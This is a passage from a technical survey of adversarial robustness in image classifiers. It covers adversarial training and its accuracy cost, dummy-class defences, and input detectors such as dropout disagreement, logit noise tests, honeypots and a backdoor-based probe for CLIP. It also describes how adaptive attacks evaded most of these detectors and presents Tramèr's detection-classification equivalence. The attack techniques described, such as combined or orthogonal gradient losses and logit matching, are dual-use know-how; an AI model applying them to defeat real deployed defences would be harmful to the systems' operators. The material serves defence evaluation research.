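N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants (β here is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while E stays the same. The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited synthetic data as good as real photographs. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, so the exact figures are unreliable. But relying on scale alone would be impractical even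 if the figures were off by a large factor, and the researchers call for better algorithms and architectures instead.

Their estimate for people is also about 90%. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network, and on average they got about 64% right. If people also correctly labelled every image the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. That assumption is generous, and three colleagues are a small sample. The attack also targeted the network, not people.

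Many of the images had visibly changed. Using the human answers and GPT-4's, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the human participants made the same wrong choice as the network. The L∞ budget was supposed to guarantee that the correct answer stayed the same, but it fails to do so for about 7% of the test set. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Invalid images explain why nobody reaches 100%, but the network trails people by about 17 points with or without them.

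### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images, and a constructed example shows why. Suppose an image has 400 weak clues, each with an average value of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and random noise of standard deviation 0.2. A classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every clue by 0.031 cancels the signal and reduces its accuracy to 46%. Suppose the image also has one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and that a change this small cannot flip. A classifier that uses only this clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours the strong clue, so the classifier loses the information in the weak ones.

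Papers on robust models rarely show the size of this loss, because they compare their models with other robust ones. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Data and budget | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to ordinary model of same or similar design | Gap to best ordinary model, ten most robust only |
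|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison that matches models by architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but about half of its matches use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points and the other gaps change by less than one point. Bunzel also ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first, but this hardly affects the averages.

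The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.50% clean accuracy, so the record robust network makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Whether the added robustness justifies those mistakes depends on how common attacks are. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust network is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. For a bank or a malware scanner, it may be a reasonable choice even when attacks are much rarer, because one successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary error.

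### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Training at 8/255 in L∞ changes each pixel value by at most 0.031. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much, if the others stay the same. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can also exceed the L∞ limit at every sharp edge, although a person would hardly notice.

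Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. The test is severe because one effective attack is enough to ruin the score. In Talluri's own tests across several norms, the gap between average and worst-case robustness on leading models was 23.5 percentage points. A RobustBench score therefore applies to one norm and one budget, and a defender who can't predict the attacker's choice should expect lower robustness.

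### Dummy classes

Some designers have tried to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training by changing the labels. Standard adversarial training puts a clean cat and an attacked cat in the same class. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, put attacked cats in a separate class. This doubles the number of classes, but they argued that each class then has a simpler boundary. When the network outputs "attacked cat", the system reports "cat". Their CIFAR-10 model reached 95.01% clean accuracy, though they said they were not trying to match the most robust models.

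Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, introduced a related method, DUCAT, and claimed that it improved both clean and robust accuracy. They had first attacked networks trained with four adversarial methods and found that, for more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks resisted or all four failed. They concluded that forcing clean and attacked images into one class was too strict. This agreement between networks does not establish that, because some images may lie close to a class boundary and others may become invalid under attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues found. New labels would not make either kind easier to recognise.

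DUCAT pairs each real class with a "dummy" class. Its training labels split their weight between the two, putting most of the weight on the real class for clean images and on the dummy for attacked ones. At test time, the system converts any dummy answer back to its real class. Wang and colleagues suggested that keeping this conversion outside the network would further hinder attackers, but a white-box attacker knows the rule and can include it in the attack.

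The conversion changes what counts as a successful attack. Write z for the logit of the true class, d for the logit of its dummy, and r for the highest logit among all the other classes, real and dummy. An attack on an ordinary classifier with these outputs succeeds when

z < max(d, r)

An attack on the complete dummy-class system succeeds only when

max(z, d) < r

Suppose the true class is "cat", with z = 4, d = 6 and r = 3. The ordinary condition holds, because 4 is less than 6. But the network's answer is "dummy cat", which the system converts to "cat", so the attack fails. AutoAttack searches for images that meet the ordinary condition, and the easiest way to meet it is usually to raise d, because the defender has trained the network to assign attacked images to the dummy class. The gradients work properly, but they lead towards a harmless answer. Levi and Kontorovich had warned of the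 same problem during training, where untargeted PGD could drift into the paired class, and they chose random targets that excluded it.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack for the complete system. It increases a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

α · CE(true class) + (1 − α) · CE(dummy class), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z − d)))

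The higher of the two logits gets more weight. With c = 2, close to the best value in Yu and colleagues' tests, the cat example gives α ≈ 0.02, so the attack almost entirely targets the dummy logit. As d falls towards z, the weights become more equal, and the attack lowers both logits until another class has the highest one. Yu and colleagues also divide the logits by the gap between the top two, for much the same reason that Croce and Hein rescaled theirs.

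DUCAT was tested on top of standard PGD adversarial training and two variants, MART and Consistency. All figures are accuracies at an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The longer attack also tries to make the classifier predict specific wrong classes.

| Data and training method | Clean | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
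| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

Against the first model, DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result within three steps. This suggests that the choice of objective mattered far more than the strength of the search. An evaluator could have corrected the objective without a new loss by giving each class the higher of its two scores, as Levi and Kontorovich already do to calculate their predictions, and attacking those combined scores. This simpler attack would have had the right objective, but it would probably have been somewhat weaker than the one by Yu and colleagues, who found that a smooth weighting worked better than a hard switch between the two logits.

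The dummy-class model's remaining 29.52% accuracy under attack is well above zero, presumably because the network still learned from attacked images, but the model loses too much robustness for its small gain in clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 models in these tests use ResNet-18, a fairly small network. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no extra data at 85.71% accuracy on clean images and 52.48% under attack. Compared with that model, the dummy-class version is about 3 points more accurate on clean images and about 23 points less accurate under attack.

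## Detectors that reject suspicious inputs

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check that can reject an input, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier and usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Most detectors check each input separately, but some look for patterns across a user's successive queries.

1. The classifier f processes the input x and produces a label.
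2. The detector computes a score g(x), which should be higher for attacked inputs than for clean ones.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold τ that the defender chose in advance.
4. If g(x) is above τ, the system rejects the input or passes it to a person. Otherwise it returns the label.

An attack on this system succeeds only if the label is wrong and the score stays below τ. The defender no longer has to recover the right label. That looks easier, and many researchers turned to detection around 2017, after attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed.

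### False alarms

A detector's true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates, and a detector that rejects everything catches every attack, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

Even a false positive rate of 5% gives 50,000 false alarms on a million clean images. If 100 attacked images are mixed in with those and the detector catches 99, only about one alarm in 500 is real. At a false positive rate of 1%, about one in 100 is real. Researchers also use the AUC, which does not depend on the detector's threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

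### What the score measures

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Most of the detectors used one of four kinds of score.

Some defences train a network to detect adversarial examples. One design adds an "attacked" class to the classifier and retrains it on ordinary images plus adversarial examples with that label. Another trains a separate network to classify images as ordinary or adversarial from their pixels. A third attaches such a network to the classifier's inner layers.

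Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. One detector relied on the observation that adversarial examples use the last patterns more than real images do. This is true on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner traced it to the black borders around the digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in real images but attacks change them. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such borders.

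**Density in feature space.** This detector takes the features φ(x), the output of the network's last hidden layer, and measures how close they lie to those of training images s with the same predicted label:

density(x) = average over s of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the contribution of a training image fades with distance. The detector rejects inputs with low density.

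**Disagreement under dropout.** Dropout switches off random units in a network, normally only during training. This detector leaves it on, runs the input through the network about 30 times, and compares the resulting probability vectors F_r(x):

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

If every run gives the same output, U is zero. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The detector rejects inputs with high U, on the theory that random changes to the network should change its output more for an adversarial example than for a real image.

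Other detectors, such as feature squeezing, compare the classifier's outputs on an image and on a simplified copy. Still others measure how noise in the input changes the logits.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first does not know a detector exists. The second knows how the defender trained it but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The third knows everything. All of them used the L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner had built against defensive distillation.

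The attacker with no knowledge should be easy to catch, and several designers had reported near-perfect results against older attacks. Results were worse against the stronger attack. The network on the inner layers had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. The two detectors trained on whole images caught about 98% on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they reached 70% only by flagging 40% of clean images. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time. Dropout did best, catching 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

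For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits z₁ to z_N, and the detector outputs a number D(x) that is positive when it judges the input to be attacked. The merged logits are

Gᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) for the N real classes, and G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · (largest zᵢ(x))

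If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class gets 12, so G outputs the extra class. If D is −0.5, the extra class gets 4 and G outputs the ordinary label. An attacker who makes G output a chosen real class has fooled both the classifier and the detector, and can do this with the existing attack unchanged. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because its values stay on a similar scale to the logits. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude, no single constant would balance it well against the size of the change.

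To get past the density score, the attackers added a second term to the loss that penalised any image with a lower score than the median training image. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it.

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the attacks that used the merged function. Its score, U, uses probabilities rather than logits, which brought back the scaling problem. Carlini and Wagner then removed the detector from the loss. They fixed several random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and looked for one change to the input that made all of them give the same wrong answer, because U is small when the networks agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

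Nearly every attack eventually worked, so the useful comparison is how much the attacker had to change the image. The table gives average L2 distances for targeted attacks by an attacker with full knowledge.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra "attacked" class | 2.26 | Less than 5% above undefended |
| Separate network on pixels | 2.31 | Less than 5% above undefended |
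| Network on inner layers | – | 0.227 |
| Density in feature space | 3.81 | Failed against the unaware attacker |
| Disagreement under dropout | 3.68 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, the density detector forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes than the dropout detector did, and changes of that size begin to be visible on a digit. On CIFAR-10, dropout clearly required the largest changes, with an increase that Carlini and Wagner put at about five times. They called it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, although people still could not see the changes. They argue that fooling many random versions of a network is much like attacking a network without access to its weights.

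Attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. They trained a substitute detector on separate data, attacked it, and submitted the results to the real one. Against the extra-class detector, this worked 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same method needed against an undefended network. Against dropout on MNIST, it worked 90% of the time, and making the changes 15% larger raised that to 98%.

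### Logits under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also used randomness, but added it to the input. They conjectured that attacks overfit to one exact image, so that a little noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. If y is the predicted class and i is any other class, their score is

scoreᵢ(x) = average over noise η of [zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)]

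Suppose the network labels an attacked image of a cat "dog", with logits of 12 for dog and 9 for cat. Adding noise changes these to 9 and 10, so cat's logit minus dog's rises from −3 to 1, giving cat a score of 4. For an unaltered image of a dog, the logits might move from 12 and 4 to 11.5 and 4.5, which gives cat a score of only 1. The detector rejects the input if any class's score exceeds the threshold for that class, and the class that exceeds its threshold by the most can serve as a corrected label.

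Roth and colleagues reported that the test caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, with under 1% false positives. They also tried an attacker who knew about the defence and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives.

Tramèr and colleagues, who reduced that 71% to zero, explained the gap by splitting the score into two parts. The average over noise is large when noise often changes the answer. The other part, z_y(x) − zᵢ(x), is large when the network is unusually confident. An attack that minimises the change to the input stops just past the class boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. PGD goes further past the boundary and makes the network abnormally confident. Averaging PGD over noise makes the answer more stable under noise but does not remove the abnormal confidence.

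The remedy was to copy a real image. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and ran PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The attacked image x′ then had ordinary logits for its new class. This alone cut detection to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the detector that combined ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged the same objective over noise, detection fell to zero.

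Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same attack. Their version matched the average logits of a whole class, with and without noise. Detection fell to 2.2% or less at a false positive rate of 5%, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector by replacing its formula with a small neural network that took the clean and noisy logits as inputs. They trained it on examples from their own attack. It caught 62.7% of new examples, but an attack aimed at the retrained detector reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. After many rounds of attacking and retraining, the rate was still only 2.9%. They concluded that no detector can rely on logit statistics, because a classifier can work well without its logits behaving in this way.

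However, their experiments used an ordinary classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another image's logits is much harder on an adversarially trained network, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on such a network.

### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to build a detector that attackers couldn't evade by hiding one sign of an attack at a time. It tests for two properties of natural images: a gradient attack can change their predicted class in a few steps, but random noise of similar size rarely does. The detector rejects an input if noise changes the predicted probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label.

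An adversarial example just past the boundary fails the noise test. The attacker can push the image deeper into the wrong class to pass, but then it is too far from the boundary and fails the step test. Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet images. After about 100 attack steps, the noise scores began to look normal and the step counts abnormal. They took this as evidence of a fundamental trade-off for the attacker, and reported a worst-case detection rate of 49% at a false positive rate of 20%. Earlier detectors had detected 0% under the same conditions. Even if the reported rates are taken at face value, the detector would wrongly flag 200,000 of every million clean images and miss about half of the attacks.

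A trade-off helps the defender only if no image passes both tests. Tramèr and colleagues searched for one on the straight line between the original image x and a high-confidence adversarial example x′:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

The attack used a binary search along the line between x and x′, running the real detector at each midpoint. It moved towards x′ if the noise test failed and back towards x if the step test failed. If both failed, it started again with a new x′. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either. The range of suitable α was sometimes so narrow that an earlier attempt, which tried 1,000 evenly spaced points, missed it.

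The detector counted steps by running the designers' PGD code, which was missing the sign operation. Tramèr and colleagues think a corrected detector would probably have been more effective, but they did not test one.

### Honeypots

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that attracts intruders so that the defender can recognise them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, built one from a backdoor, which is a hidden association between a pattern and an output. Attackers normally plant backdoors by tampering with training, but here the defender plants one by training the network to assign a given class to any image that contains certain small squares.

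An attacker who follows the gradient towards that class should find the planted shortcut first, because it is the easiest route. The resulting image activates the network's inner units in much the same pattern as the squares do. The defender records the squares' average pattern as a signature and rejects any input whose activations point in nearly the same direction.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the baseline honeypot defence's detection rate from near-perfect to 0% without enlarging the allowed change to each image. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, meaning it almost always ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and using more layers, which stopped Carlini's attack. A more general method soon defeated a version that ignored a random sample of units.

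### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

With a classifier alone, the attacker has one quantity to increase and a simple limit on the size of the change. A detector adds a second condition, and both conditions depend on the input in complicated ways. The usual approach combines them into one loss for the attacker to minimise:

L_f(x′) + λ · g(x′)

L_f falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's target class, g is the detector's score, and λ sets their relative importance. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why combining the two terms this way often fails. If λ is too large, the search keeps lowering a detector score that is already safe while the classifier still gives the right answer. If λ is too small, the search keeps pushing a classifier that is already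 fooled while the detector still flags the image. They call this perturbation waste, because the attacker uses up limited perturbation on a condition that the image already meets. The right λ is not known in advance, and it may change during the search.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops λ. At each step, the attacker follows only the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not give the target class, and only the detector's gradient if it does.

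This can still go round in circles when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step undoes the last. The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the conflicting part. Let a be the direction that most helps against the classifier and b the direction that most helps against the detector. When working on the classifier, the attacker moves along

u = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b

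If a = (3, 4) and b = (−1, 0), then a·b = −3, so a step along a would make progress against the classifier but lose ground against the detector. The formula gives u = (0, 4). A small step along u still helps against the classifier and leaves the detector's score unchanged. When working on the detector, the attacker swaps a and b in the formula. If a and b lie along the same line, u is zero. A step along a then serves both aims if the two point the same way, but if they point in opposite directions, no small step can make progress on one aim without losing ground on the other.

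Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on the honeypot and three other published detectors. Dense layer analysis uses a network that takes the classifier's inner activations as input. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that is given a transformed image. The steganalysis detector checks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often a targeted attack succeeded when the detector had a false positive rate of 5%. The pixel budgets are in L∞, and 0.031 is the usual 8/255.

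| Detector | Data | Originally reported, 0.01 | Better new attack, 0.01 | Better new attack, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Even when the honeypot's threshold was strict enough to reject half of all clean images, 93% of attacks at the smaller budget succeeded. The steganalysis result is less direct evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

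Orthogonal steps sometimes did worse than selective steps. Against dense layer analysis at the smaller budget, they succeeded 37.4% of the time, compared with 83% for selective steps. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying either method blindly to a new defence.

### Training the detector on attacks against it

If adversarial training works for classifiers, it might also work for detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training a detector this way. But adversarial training is not enough when the detector sees only the logits, as Hosseini and colleagues showed by repeatedly retraining such a detector.

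The per-class detectors in the 2020 study of thirteen defences did better than the detectors described so far. Their designers trained each one on attacked images from other classes, and the two versions had robust accuracies of 11% and 37%. Tramèr and colleagues note that even 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. They suspect this is because the training taught the detectors for the wrong classes to give attacked images low scores, but didn't teach the detector for the true class to keep its score high.

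### A planted backdoor in CLIP

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) revives the honeypot idea to defend CLIP, a widely used model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so a separate honeypot for each class would not work. Wang and colleagues instead plant a single backdoor that responds to attacks in general.

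They do this by editing one layer's weight matrix W, without any training:

W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

The vector t represents the typical effect of an attack on the layer's input. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the differences between 1,000 attacked ImageNet images and their clean originals, favouring directions that clean images hardly use. The vector y is an output direction that clean images also hardly use. An input equal to t adds y to the layer's output, and an input at right angles to t adds nothing. The detector's score is the size of the output along y, and the threshold is the value that 5% of clean calibration images exceed.

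The system repairs flagged images instead of rejecting them. It takes two gradient steps that move the image's internal representation away from where it was, then one step towards the region that clean images occupy. A clean image flagged by mistake is therefore still classified, but more slowly and with some loss of accuracy. Classifying an image takes about 4 milliseconds if the detector passes it and 57 if the system has to repair it. Across 16 datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%, while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of only 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%.

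Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on ImageNet, again with ten steps at 1/255. It maximises

CE(f(x′), y) − β · max(p(x′) − τ, 0)

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss of the edited model f, y is now the correct class, p is the detector's score, and β serves the same purpose as λ. With β = 0, the attack doesn't take the detector into account, and accuracy is 39.6%. At β = 0.1, accuracy falls to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model under the same attack. At β = 1, it rises to 34.7%, as expected from perturbation waste.

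The 27.2% is probably too high. Wang and colleagues tried only three non-zero values of β and did not report selective or orthogonal steps. More importantly, their loss measures the classifier's error on the attacked image, but the system classifies flagged images only after repairing them. The repair's two steps away from the original representation raised average robust accuracy across the 16 datasets from 22.3% to 52.3%. An attack on the complete system would include the repair in the loss and average over the repair's random starting point.

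Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of loss matters. An attack that tried to separate the image from its correct description, with 50 steps at 4/255, left 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy further with only 10 steps at 1/255, because it took the detector into account.

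## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying it

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that, given unlimited computing time, detection is easier than classification only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Anyone with a detector that works at budget ε can build a classifier that works at ε/2, and the reverse is also true. Researchers can therefore quickly check a published detector by converting the claim about detection into one about classification, where past results are much better known.

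### Robust risk with and without rejection

Robust risk is one minus robust accuracy. For a classifier h, an input x with correct label y, and a distance d, it is

the probability that h(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The unaltered input counts as one of the allowed x̂. Now let g be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it outputs either a label or "reject". Its robust risk with detection is

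the probability that g(x) ≠ y, or that g(x̂) is a wrong label for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Rejecting an attacked input is therefore a success, but rejecting a clean one is an error.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose g has low robust risk with detection at ε. Tramèr uses g to build a classifier h, which handles an input x̂ as follows.

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, output that label.
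2. If g rejects x̂, search every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, take a clean input x on which g is robust at ε, and let an attacker move it to any x̂ within ε/2. If g accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

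d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So g's label for x′ must also be y. The classifier h is correct in every case without access to x, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as g's at ε.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. A real cat is at 0 on a line and a real dog is at 10. The system g labels points between −1 and 1 "cat" and points between 9 and 11 "dog", and rejects everything else, so it is robust at ε = 8. If an attacker moves the cat to 3.5, h searches from −0.5 to 7.5, where the only label g gives is "cat", so h answers correctly. If the attacker moves the cat to 5.5, h searches from 1.5 to 9.5, where the only label g gives is "dog", so h answers wrongly. The proof does not rule out this error because it covers only moves of up to ε/2, which is 4 here.

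This construction does not reduce clean accuracy. When g accepts a clean input, h copies g's label, and when g wrongly rejects one, h may still classify it correctly.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts with a classifier h that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs h on x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that h labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs h's label for x̂.

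Suppose h is robust on x, and the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x. Then h gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. It also gives the label y to everything within ε/2 of x. The midpoint between x and x̂ belongs to both regions, so the two labels must be the same and the detector's answer is correct. (The L∞ and L2 norms always allow such a midpoint.)

This construction does reduce clean accuracy, because the detector accepts a clean input only if h gives the same label to every input around it. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals h's robust accuracy. If the measured accuracies of Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 network were exact, the construction would turn that network into a detector for attacks of up to 16/255. The detector would reject at least one clean image in five, because the network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 20 points below its clean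 accuracy.

Tramèr points out that engineers have long known the same relationship in error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct errors caused by noise. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. Two flipped bits cannot turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct one error by choosing the nearest valid message. Clean inputs correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

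### A plausibility check

Tramèr illustrates the check with two invented claims. The first is that a defence with detection has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which might not surprise a reviewer. The second is that a plain classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The reviewer would be suspicious of the second claim, because the best classifier at the time, trained without extra real images, reached about 79%. Yet by the theorem, if the first claim is true, a classifier with the accuracy in the second must also exist.

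The gap is smaller today. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so the current record at 4/255 has to be estimated. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two. A straight line between those points gives 84%. The older classifier lost about 3 points for each extra 1/255, and the same rate of loss would put the newer one at about 87%. A claim of 90% would still beat the record, but by perhaps 3 to 6 points instead of 11.

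Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Some of their designers had reported only error rates, so he used a cautious bound:

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − clean error

For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, and subtracting them from 100% leaves 56%. The same image may be subtracted twice in this bound, so the designers' real claims could be stronger still. The table shows eight of the 16 comparisons.

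| Data | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

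Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, often by a wide margin. The MNIST claim in the top row cannot be true, because its budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one for the other. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr thinks the few who tried adaptive ones probably made them too weak. None of the designers had mentioned that their results implied a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a mistaken mathematical proof, which is that the method appears to yield a much stronger result that its authors never discuss.

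Passing the check, however, is no evidence that a detector works, because the check can catch exaggerated claims but can miss modest ones that are false. The 66% in the table is for the noise test of Roth and colleagues, which passed although Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it completely. It would have failed if Roth and colleagues had reported only their results against ordinary PGD, and not those against an attacker who knew about the defence. The 7% in the bottom row is for the two-test detector of Yu, Hu and colleagues, which exceeded the record by only two points and turned out to stop nothing.

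### Certified detectors

Some detectors come with a proof, so their figures do not depend on which attacks were tried. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) trains classifiers for which a fast calculation can often prove that no allowed change to the input alters the answer. If the calculation fails, the system flags the input. This guarantees that it flags every adversarial example within the budget, though it also flags some harmless inputs. The method is an efficient version of Tramèr's converse that replaces the search with a proof. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes a looser version without the proof, in which an adversarially trained classifier abstains whenever an input is close to its decision boundary.

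In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained the classifier and detector together as one network with an extra "abstain" class. They used interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest possible value of every unit in the network, to prove that an attacked input would receive either its correct label or "abstain". On CIFAR-10, the proven accuracy with detection was about 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255 and 32% for up to 16/255. Tramèr compared this with the best certified classifier at half those perturbation sizes, which had 39% and 33%. Given the theorem, one would expect such a close match if neither approach has a hidden advantage.

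This is only weak support, though. Tramèr concedes that unlimited computation would certainly help a certified classifier, because it could check every allowed change one by one. The systems also performed poorly even without an attack. The detector trained for 16/255 got 66% of unaltered images wrong, leaving few correct results for an attacker to change. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) later improved the method by using several abstain classes, with a training penalty to stop the network from using only a few of them.

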